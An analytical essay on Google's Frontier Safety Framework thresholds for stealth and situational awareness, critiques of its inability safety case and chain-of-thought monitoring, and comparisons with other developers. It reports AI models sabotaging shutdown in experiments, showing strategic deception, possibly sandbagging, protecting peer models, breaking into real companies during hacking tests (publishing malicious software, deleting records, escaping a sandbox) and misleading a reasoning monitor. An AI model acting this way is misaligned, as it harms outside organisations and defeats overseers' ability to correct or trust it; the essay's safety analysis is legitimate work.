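Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. People use this ability to plan a journey, and models use it to plan a software project. Google is concerned that a model could also use it against the people who oversee it.

### The two levels

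In version 3.0, Google DeepMind divides this concern into two abilities. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its setting, such as which tools it has or who checks its work. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches level 1 when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

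A model reaches level 2 when Google cannot rule out the danger of it undermining human control, even with an automated monitor reading its chain of thought. The chain of thought is the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer or act. The monitor can search this text for signs that the model is planning something against its overseers.

For level 1, Google suggests such a monitor, which it "may" apply in high-stakes internal uses where the model poses a significant risk to human control. For level 2, it offers only "future work". Google has therefore described the point at which its one safeguard fails without saying what it would do then. It is candid about this, but a developer that cannot safely monitor a model can still keep it away from sensitive work or stop using it, and Google could have included these steps without further research.

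The words "cannot rule out" reverse the usual burden of proof. For the cyber threshold, someone has to find that a model can give attackers enough help, whereas here Google has to find that the model lacks the relevant ability. This suits the risk, because a model that is good at hiding what it does would leave little evidence of that ability.

The phrase doesn't specify how much doubt is too much. Suppose Google is 97 per cent confident that a model could not undermine human control. That is enough on a loose reading, but on a strict one the remaining 3 per cent puts the model at level 1, and hardly any advanced model would ever be below it. Google gives no figure, so its experts decide. Their decision had little effect in version 3.0, because a model at level 1 faced no binding rule.

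### An argument that ignores the model's aims

To rule out the danger, Google does not try to prove that its models mean well. It argues that they are not able to do severe harm. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Google DeepMind applied it to Gemini 3 Pro that November. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A misaligned model would do severe harm by sabotaging code, sabotaging research or distorting decisions.
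2. Each of these would take basic situational awareness, and stealth at the level of the most skilled people.
3. Tests show that the model lacks these abilities.
4. So the model is very unlikely to cause severe harm, whatever its aims.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro names the three kinds of sabotage but gives no examples. A model that writes software might, for instance, leave a flaw in a security system. One that runs safety experiments might make a dangerous successor look safe, and one that advises managers might leave out facts that would have changed their minds. In each case people would keep using and trusting the model, whereas if it openly refused to be switched off, people would notice immediately.

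A model with bad aims and enough skill would behave well while people were testing it. This weakens the argument that a model can be trusted with otherwise dangerous abilities because it has behaved well throughout training and testing. An argument that the model lacks those abilities avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on the model's aims. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wanted a safety case to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control".

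The drawback of an argument from inability is that it weakens as the model's relevant skills improve, and Google is working to improve some of them. An assistant that understands which tools and permissions it has is a better assistant. An argument from good aims, if anyone could make a convincing one, would still hold for a more capable model with the same aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) call the weakening of the inability argument a fundamental concern. They want a safety case based on inability to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

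### How much stealth would sabotage take?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the version of the argument written for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, with limited involvement from Google DeepMind. They praised the argument for its clear structure and for making its tests public, then looked for ways it could fail.

The most important objection concerns stealth. Google's researchers had reasoned by analogy with employees that, because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, a model under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled to do so. Barrett and colleagues found no case studies or data to support this step and treat it as an "intuitive analogy".

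They also offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls, and this took no skill at deception.

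Both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have done the same on purpose. But if reviewers can miss a disastrous mistake, they can presumably miss a deliberate flaw that looks like one. A model that only has to get one bad change past review may need far less stealth than one that has to hide a plan for months. It probably wouldn't get many chances, though, because engineers investigate disasters of this size and would scrutinize whatever had written the code.

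How much the counterexamples weaken the argument depends on what counts as severe harm. For their review, Barrett and colleagues set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The CrowdStrike failure meets it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital's loss does not. Shah and colleagues used "severe" only for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and neither event comes close to that. The claim about stealth therefore looks doubtful for very large industrial accidents and more plausible for a global catastrophe.

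How much stealth a model needs also depends on its access. The original safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few researchers or most of a company with about 185,000 employees. A flaw that might harm nobody in an experimental tool could reach an enormous number of people through Android or Chrome before anyone found it. Barrett and colleagues could not tell which uses Google's researchers had in mind.

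Google's documents also differ on how much stealth is needed. The definition of level 1 describes a model that can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", but the threat model requires stealth that matches the best humans. A model could slip past basic checks and still be much less stealthy than a professional spy. Google can reply that the definition asks for enough stealth to threaten human control and that the threat model shows how much is enough, but this reply depends on how well the analogy with employees holds.

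The claim about situational awareness seems safer. Google's researchers cite two papers as evidence of an expert consensus that a misaligned model would need a basic level of it. Barrett and colleagues think the papers support only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. They may be right about the papers, but it is hard to see how a model could plan against its overseers if it knew nothing about its situation. Google's argument also doesn't need this claim. If severe harm really requires exceptional stealth, a model without that stealth can't cause it, however well the model understands its situation.

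### Other routes to harm

Code, research and decisions cover much of what a model does inside an AI company, but perhaps not everything that could go wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe harm spread over two generations of models. A model in use today might weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much and stop checking. A later model could then exploit the weakness. Deliberate damage would count as sabotage, so the argument would still apply. But if staff had merely grown careless, today's model could weaken the safety systems even if it passed every stealth test.

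It is also unclear whether the three kinds of sabotage cover an older scenario, in which a model copies itself to another company's computers. When Google dropped version 1.0's autonomy threshold, Google DeepMind explained that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. But a model that copies itself this way has not obviously sabotaged any code, research or decision. Google might answer that the model would first have to defeat the security guarding it, which would take code sabotage or something like it. That is plausible for a well-guarded model, but the argument depends on how good the security is, and version 3.0 recommends no security level for models at the misalignment thresholds.

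### Gemini 3 Pro's results

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on eleven situational awareness challenges and four stealth challenges. One passage of its report mentions five stealth tests, but the published result covers four. In one awareness challenge, the task requires a longer answer than the model's settings allow it to write at a time. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes its settings. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support requests under a set of rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. The model can work faster by breaking the rules, and the challenge measures whether it can break them without being penalised.

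Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Google concluded that the model had not reached level 1 and therefore could not have reached level 2. Overall, it did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models. It improved notably on two awareness challenges but did much worse on one stealth challenge, and in many cases it scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

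The lack of progress in stealth and situational awareness is mildly reassuring. The same model had nearly doubled the number of hard cyber challenges that Gemini models could solve, so these two abilities apparently do not improve at the same rate as every other skill. A more worrying explanation is that the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities. The results also depend on the model trying to succeed. Google's checks found no deliberate underperformance, although some transcripts showed the model recognising that it was in an artificial environment.

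Four challenges are a very coarse measure of stealth, the ability that most of the argument depends on. The model solved one, and solving another would have doubled its score. Google does not say in the report how many challenges a model must solve to reach level 1, so readers know that one is too few but not whether two or three would be enough.

Google ran each challenge 50 times. In the cyber tests a single success was enough, but a model that fails at sabotage may alert the people it is trying to deceive. Suppose a model could carry out an act of sabotage unnoticed once in every thousand tries. It would probably fail all 50 attempts in testing. If it tried the same sabotage in 100,000 real tasks, it would succeed about 100 times but fail about 99,900 times, and somebody should notice those failures. Low reliability therefore offers protection, as long as the failures don't look like ordinary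 bugs.

### What outside testers found

Google also had outside specialists test the model. One group examined whether it could sabotage AI research, for example by interfering with work on its successors. The testers found it better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They judged it unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm this way by itself when used inside the company. Google's experts agreed that it could not yet reliably carry out such sabotage from start to finish without help.

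This is probably better evidence for Google's conclusion than the four stealth challenges, because the testers directly examined one of the three feared kinds of sabotage. The outside test also showed more danger from Gemini 3 Pro than from its predecessors, while Google's own tests showed hardly any increase.

In other tests, outside evaluators examined what the model tends to do by putting it in situations where it could gain something through deception or sabotage. They checked whether it would deceive a user or developer about what it had done, or sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google does not report how often this happened or what the circumstances were.

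In its reply, Google accepts that the deceptive behaviour could occur in real use, in rare situations where the model works as an agent, and could affect users' experience. But its experts considered it "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm", because the model had too little stealth and situational awareness.

That reply is consistent with the argument from inability, which is supposed to hold whatever a model's aims are. The finding also shows why Google was wise not to rely on good aims. But "user experience" is a rather mild description. If an agent tells a small company that it has backed up the accounts when it has not, and the company then deletes the originals, the company loses its records, even though this is far from severe harm.

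The reply also will not hold for long. If a later model keeps the same tendency to deceive and becomes much better at stealth, Google will no longer be able to discount the tendency and will have to train it away or catch the deception as it happens.

### Reading the model's reasoning

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described two safety cases for models that might work against human control. A developer first argues that the model is incapable of doing so. When that stops being true, the developer argues that a monitor would catch the deception, and supports this with a test in which people try to defeat the monitoring. When neither argument holds, the model has reached level 2.

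All this depends on the model's reasoning being readable and on the text being a fair record of it. Google DeepMind therefore checked how readable Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning was, both by reviewing examples by hand and by applying two standard measures. On these measures, 99.98 per cent of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 per cent appeared informative about the model's output. Neither figure was lower than for the previous generation.

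The figures are good evidence that the model has not drifted into a private language, which would have made monitoring useless. They are much weaker evidence that the text contains everything that matters, because they can show only that the reasoning makes sense and fits the answer. Reasoning can do both and still leave something out, just as an employee can write a clear expenses report, with a sensible reason for each item, without mentioning that one of the dinners was with a relative.

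They also cannot show how the model would reason when concealment would be useful. The example that Google prints in full is about which animals swim better than they fly, a question that gives a model no reason to conceal its reasoning. Even the remaining 0.15 per cent of transcripts could matter if they were not random. Out of a million transcripts, that is 1,500. They are harmless if they are garbled answers to odd questions, but less so if uninformative reasoning is more common when a model is misbehaving.

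Google also has a reason to trust the text because of how it trained the model. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks safe, the model may learn to write safe-looking reasoning without changing its behavior. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google rewarded shorter reasoning but otherwise, "with some minor exceptions", calculated rewards without looking at the reasoning. Google believes this put little pressure on the model to misdescribe what it was doing. This precaution is sensible and arguably more informative than either percentage, because it concerns the cause of the problem. But outsiders can't check whether the exceptions were minor.

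Google limits its conclusion to tasks "where reasoning is necessary". A model that must plan many steps ahead probably has to write down some of the plan, where a monitor can find it, but a harmful act that takes little thought need not involve writing anything revealing. Monitoring the model's written reasoning therefore makes sense if severe harm always takes long and careful scheming. The CrowdStrike example suggests that one bad change can be enough. If so, the most dangerous act may be among those that leave a monitor the least to read.

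A model's reasoning can also become unreadable for reasons unrelated to scheming. A developer might adopt a new design that reasons more efficiently but in a form people cannot follow. Version 2.0 would have put a capable model at level 2 as soon as monitoring stopped being adequate, whatever the cause. A model could therefore reach level 2 because its developer chose a more efficient design, even if the model's aims had not changed.

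### A promotion or a downgrade?

Google has changed the name of this risk and its place in the framework. Version 3.0 replaced "deceptive alignment" with "misalignment", so the risk no longer had to involve a system that undermines control on purpose. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind turned level 1 into the stealth and situational awareness TCL and put it in the same section as the ML R&D thresholds.

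| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | Deceptive alignment | Misalignment | ML R&D and misalignment |
| Level 1 | CCL | CCL, "illustrative" | TCL |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | For high-stakes deployments | Possible for high-stakes internal ones | Applied if internal risk is otherwise unacceptable |
| Level 2 | CCL, no safeguard yet | CCL, no safeguard yet | Removed |
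| Rule for accepting the risk | None yet | None | Yes |

Google has clearly made its procedures stricter. Once a model reaches the new level, Google commits to periodically assessing the remaining misalignment risk, considering the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's defences. The assessments have to be periodic because the risk can grow while the model stays the same, for instance if staff give it access to more systems. Google also says it will add safeguards such as monitoring if the risk from internal use is unacceptable. Version 3.0 required none of this. In June 2026, Google set out a plan for the AI agents it uses internally.

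Google has lowered its estimate of the harm. The definition still describes a model that might significantly undermine human control, but it now marks the point where harm could be significant rather than severe. Google does not explain why the same ability became less serious between September and April. The change also means that the framework requires no early warning threshold for stealth, because Google sets alert thresholds only for CCLs. Its stated aim of telling governments about a dangerous model also applies only to CCLs. The safety cases that Google expected in February 2025 are now compulsory only for a model that reaches an ML R&D threshold.

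Google seems to reason that misalignment becomes severe when a model is also good at AI research, because such a model would have both the skill and the access to interfere with its successors. This makes sense for the sabotage of research but less sense for distorted decisions, since a model could give a government or a company's board disastrous advice without being able to train a neural network. A model with mediocre research skills would be at the lower level however stealthy it became.

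Lowering the tier also weakens the argument from inability, according to which severe harm requires stealth at the level of the best humans. If the threshold now concerns lesser harm, less stealth should be enough to reach it, and the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital cases become much more relevant. A test of whether a model can match the most skilled people would then be too lenient.

The removal of level 2 probably matters least for now, because Google had no plan for a model that reached it. But only level 2 marked the point at which reading a model's reasoning is no longer a sufficient safeguard. An assessment under version 3.1 can still take this into account, since it has to consider how well the safeguards work, but outsiders no longer have a named threshold to ask about.

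Version 3.1 also lets Google accept a model at the stealth level because of how it tends to behave, which brings back the argument from good aims. Google would have had trouble making that argument for Gemini 3 Pro, because outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency to deceive in some circumstances. As models improve, developers will eventually have to rely partly on how they behave, so the option is reasonable in principle for a better-behaved model, but a good record in tests would not be enough evidence.

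On balance, version 3.1 gives more protection than version 3.0 against a model that has just reached the stealth level, because Google now has to act when a model reaches it. But version 3.1 gives less guidance on a model far beyond that level.

### Has a newer Gemini model reached it?

Gemini 3 Pro was below level 1 in November 2025 and would presumably be below the new level too, since the definition has hardly changed. It is less clear whether later models are below it. Helen King said in July 2026 that no model had reached a critical level, but her statement does not cover stealth and situational awareness, which no longer have one.

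In October 2026, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the stealth level and added a broader "holistic" assessment of the risk of losing control, including the key assumptions behind it. It also checked the model for cheating and overreach. Version 3.1 requires an assessment of the remaining misalignment risk once a model has reached the stealth level, but Google can do one sooner, so the broader assessment does not by itself show that Argon has reached that level.

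Gemini 4 Carbon, which followed two weeks later, may be a harder case. Kavukcuoglu presents its "long horizon capabilities", or ability to work on long tasks, as one of its main strengths. Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at sabotage tended to fail when they required many steps, so a model that is better at long tasks in general could well be better at sabotage too. Carbon's model card is missing, so the question remains open.

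## What tests and incidents show about shutdown, deception and break-ins

AI models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, and in 2026 several broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. How well these cases fit Google's framework depends on whether the model pursued an aim nobody had given it, whether it understood its situation, whether it hid what it was doing, and whether the harm could have been severe.

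### Palisade's shutdown experiment

News coverage linked the framework to an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade reported early results in mid-2025 and published a paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, that September. Palisade placed a model in an isolated computer environment and asked it to solve a short series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. After a few problems, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the machine down, so a model that carried on could not submit its answers. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

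OpenAI's o3 often resisted shutdown, and other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so less often. Even when told to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs, according to BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety.

Google DeepMind's July 2025 reanalysis, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a close copy of Palisade's environment, with 1,000 runs per condition.

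| Conditions | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| Told that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but also told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, including trying to hand in answers the model already had. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Still, some of the failures after the advance instruction were attempts to disable the shutdown.

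In those runs, the motive given in the model's written reasoning was always the need to finish the task, or at least save its progress. When the researchers' instructions put shutdown ahead of the maths, the resistance disappeared. The same wording also prevented resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the researchers accept that the behaviour might return with more runs or in a different environment.

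Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording in their environment and found that it worked less well than theirs. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week BlueDot project repeated part of the experiment with Palisade's code. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. This is slightly surprising because Palisade's rate was 23.4 per cent, but chance could explain the difference. With Google DeepMind's instructions, o4-mini never resisted. The replication was small and tested only one model, but it is useful because Google has an obvious interest in an innocent explanation for its own model's behaviour.

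### A survival drive, or a means to an end

The reanalysis makes it much less likely that the models resisted because they valued their own survival. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped and replaced, but Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to harm nobody wanted, than of a model with its own agenda.

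But Google's threshold concerns instrumental reasoning, which does not require a wish to survive. A model that disables a shutdown to finish its maths has reasoned that staying on serves its goal. One commenter on the reanalysis objected on these grounds, arguing that staying on helps with almost any task, as do many other things people would not want a model to do. Developers can instruct a model not to do the ones they think of, but they will not think of them all.

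Someone replying in the same discussion distinguished a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. In the general form, training has given the model a habit of preserving itself whatever the task. The person replying argued that the narrow form explains all the results. The commenter saw no real difference, because a model that thinks harder will notice that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

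The results fit the narrow reading better, since the resistance vanished when the task was already finished. But the commenter is worried about later models, and these experiments cannot settle that question. They do show that compliance can depend heavily on how instructions are worded, which is a concern for anyone writing them for an agent that will run for days.

Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might be copying human patterns in their training data. Either explanation would make this behaviour closer to misalignment than Palisade's result, because nobody asked the models to protect each other. Researchers could check whether a clear order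 of priorities removes this behaviour too.

Palisade's experiment is a weak example of the loss of control described in headlines, because the user set the models' goal and only a set of maths answers was at stake. It is also unclear whether the models treated the shutdown as real.

### Models that recognise a test

When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance warning of the shutdown, its reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it did not comply. When the researchers had told it beforehand to comply, there were far fewer failures, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them. Most of the runs in which it seemed to disobey that instruction may therefore have been attempts to solve a puzzle.

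This suspicion makes the behaviour less sinister, but it also makes the perfect compliance in the high-stakes version weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that does not believe it will be wiped has little reason to resist.

A more serious possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might do this to avoid restrictions or because it has learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to retraining. Google DeepMind found no sign of sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro.

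Google's safety margin can account for a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability, but not for a model that deliberately underperforms. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities is especially vulnerable, because the model could underperform on the stealth and situational awareness tests too.

To sandbag successfully, a model would have to recognise the test, have a reason to fail it, and leave that reason out of its written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Google's finding is reassuring if the model would have written down any reason to fail, but it covers only one model at one time.

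A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, if it treats its actions as having no real consequences. Developers can usually discount harm done in a simulation, but in 2026 several models mistook the real internet for a test.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

Developers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic bought some of these exercises from Irregular, a security testing company. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

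Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three break-ins and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and called the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic also said there that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

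| Model | What it did | What its reasoning took the target to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Entered an outside machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | Reached its length limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data and deleted records | A real company, included in the exercise | Lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | A simulation | Ran out of time |
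| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's system | A simulation, until late in the run | Stopped by itself |

None of the models seems to have had an aim beyond the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 even tried to give up, which is nearly the opposite of resisting shutdown. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it used a command meant to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run, and also looked for other ways to reach the target, which led it to a stranger's machine.

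Opus 4.7 showed more awareness of its situation, finding a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and recognising that the site and its users were real. When Anthropic later paused replays of the run and asked whether Claude had permission to access the system, the model answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it always acknowledged that nobody had. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it acted against the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit note from the operator cut that share to zero.

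The internal research model behaved best. It broke into one company's system, realised the company was real, and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent chance of stopping, it would have needed about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

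### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

The case that worried Anthropic most began when Mythos 5 found a document suggesting that its fictional target would install a particular piece of software. No software by that name existed on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, so the model tried to publish a malicious version there. It spent much of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

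PyPI removed the software within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that routinely install new software to inspect it. One company's system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used those credentials to enter the company's live database.

This may not have been an honest mistake. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the run, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged that it was dealing with real systems for only 1 per cent of its actions. It evidently could recognise the signs of a real system, but seldom did so once it had a plan to protect.

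Anthropic then edited the evidence at the point where the model committed to the plan. Stronger signs of a real target raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22 per cent of replays.

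These results are the strongest evidence that something was wrong with the model as well as the test. A person who sincerely thought an exercise was simulated would change course on learning it was real, but Mythos 5 mostly changed what it said rather than what it did. The replays are limited, however, because each begins after the model has taken many questionable steps, and models tend to continue the pattern of a transcript.

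Anthropic has partly traced the problem to its own choices. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the version without these exercises because employees found it more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In later simulations designed to provoke the same behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

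The newer models did severe harm only when they had said that the setting was simulated, and in these exercises they were right. That is reassuring only if they rarely mistake a real setting for a simulation. If a model made that mistake in 2 per cent of real cases, and did harm in 40 per cent of the cases it believed were simulated, it would do harm in 0.8 per cent of real cases. Anthropic suspects that training makes the mistake more likely, because so many training environments are simulations.

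### Gemini, Meta's model and a shared exercise

Google confirmed in September 2026 that Gemini had a similar accident in May, when it entered three companies' systems during an exercise run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords until it got in in one case, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public collection of code. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly took no information.

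On these facts, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, but three cases are weak evidence. If the cases were independent, a model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three about one time in eight. Anthropic's replays are another reason for caution, because its research model had originally stopped in the same way but usually did not stop in the replays.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, confirmed the break-ins in a short statement. She said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with the testing company on changes to its process. She did not describe how Gemini reasoned before it stopped, which we would need to know to compare it with Claude. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the developers in late July, so Google's confirmation came about seven weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal had reported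 the break-ins.

Meta had disclosed its own case in early August. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model got onto the internet through a configuration error in Irregular's testing and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta promised a report after its investigation. Its statement does not establish whether the model had identified its target as real, so the case shows little more than that the problem was not confined to Claude and Gemini. OpenAI reported a similar error in an Irregular exercise, in which its model exploited a real website (Willison, 2026).

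These cases involve several companies but are not fully independent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single scenario whose fictional company name matched a real domain. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The firm argues that the incidents reveal little about any particular model, because the real site had poor security and most advanced models could easily have broken into it.

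That point is fair about hacking ability but less convincing about behaviour, because the models reacted very differently when they saw signs that a target was real, and Irregular has its own reasons to stress the set-up. A rate of one in 10,000 is also less reassuring when a developer runs many tests, and Anthropic's first search alone covered 141,006 runs.

In OpenAI's most serious incident, in July, its models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic contrasted this with its own cases, in which Claude used a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI's incident is much closer to the danger in Google's framework because its models escaped a sealed environment, although they, like Claude, were working on a hacking exercise.

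### What a monitor would have missed

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence or evade oversight in its four cases, but there were faint signs that Mythos 5 was not entirely candid. When researchers asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of answers, and in 27 per cent when they told it that the answer was private. Tools for reading the model's internal state also gave weak hints of doubts it had not written down, though Anthropic considers those readings inconclusive.

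A model can mislead its overseers without trying to, which is the more practical problem. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 case. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

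Google's proposal to monitor written reasoning assumes that a bad plan will be recognizably bad when written out. Mythos 5's case casts doubt on this assumption, because the model wrote out its full plan and gave a mistaken reason why the plan was harmless.

Removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor detected the internal research model's harm only because the model had described it, and flagged nothing without that text. A developer could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm. That would cost more and produce more false alarms, but it would probably have caught both cases.

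### Harm without stealth

None of the break-ins came close to severe harm by any definition Google or its reviewers have used, so they do not refute Google's claim that severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled people. The lack of severe harm was partly luck, because Mythos 5's software reached security companies that expect to handle malicious programs. A package with a more popular name might have reached hospitals or banks.

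But the cases do weaken the claim. Each Claude run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models hid nothing from the people testing them. Even so, Anthropic found the three cases it reported in July only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and it did not find the January case until August. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. A model needs no stealth when nobody is watching closely, so how much it needs depends partly on its overseers.

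Google could reply that ordinary use is better protected. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth, which partly supports this. But developers switch such filters off for hacking tests to find out what the model can do. New models whose abilities nobody has yet measured therefore have the least protection, so it makes little sense to rely on their lack of skill during these tests.

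The break-ins also complicate the other half of Google's argument, that a dangerous model would need situational awareness. Mythos 5 did harm partly because it misjudged its situation, or rationalized a mistaken view of it, while Gemini apparently stopped because it understood its situation correctly. Google treats low scores on situational awareness as reassuring, which is right for the risk of scheming, but they may also be a warning that a model could do harm through recklessness.

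An agent may also deceive people to complete an assigned task. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent had created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Ortutay reports that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off some safeguards. This case is closer to the framework's concern than Anthropic's four cases, because the agent deceived a real person. But that person was an outsider, and a model that lies to outsiders to finish a task is not necessarily hiding from its developer.

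A threat model based on stealth therefore covers only part of the danger. An AI model can openly exceed its intended bounds to complete a task people gave it, and this would not meet the stealth threshold in Google's framework. Google's check of Gemini 4 Argon for cheating and overreach addresses this problem more directly, but no threshold depends on it.

Some of the remedies are simple, such as specifying which systems are off limits, which the instructions for Anthropic's exercises never did. When researchers offered the internal research model a permitted way to quit, it always gave up soon after losing its target. But instructions become less effective as a model keeps working. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. A developer that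 wants to keep a model off the internet for 30 hours therefore has to disconnect it and check that the connection is closed.

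## How other developers define and assess the same risks

Google's main rivals worry about much the same dangers, but they look for different evidence and set different thresholds. The table compares version 3.1 of Google's framework with the rules in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and its older Preparedness Framework, and with the tests in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

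| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Exploratory CCL | Named as a risk, but with no level set | Tested with a word game between two models |
| Trigger for action on AI research | AI has substantially sped up progress, or can do a whole team's work | "High" or "Critical" ability in AI self-improvement | Not among the card's tests |
| Basis for action on misalignment | Enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out a threat to human control | Three tiers of autonomy and deception, mostly exploratory | Measured rates of lying, sabotage and similar behaviour |
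| What must follow | Acceptable remaining risk before external release, and before high-risk internal use for AI research and misalignment | Acceptable remaining risk before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Penalties in training, and safeguards suited to the model's abilities |

Anthropic sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress, and it has published long studies of how its own models misbehave. According to METR's December 2025 survey, Meta's policy also sets capability thresholds. In early 2026, Meta let METR examine its most capable internal models.

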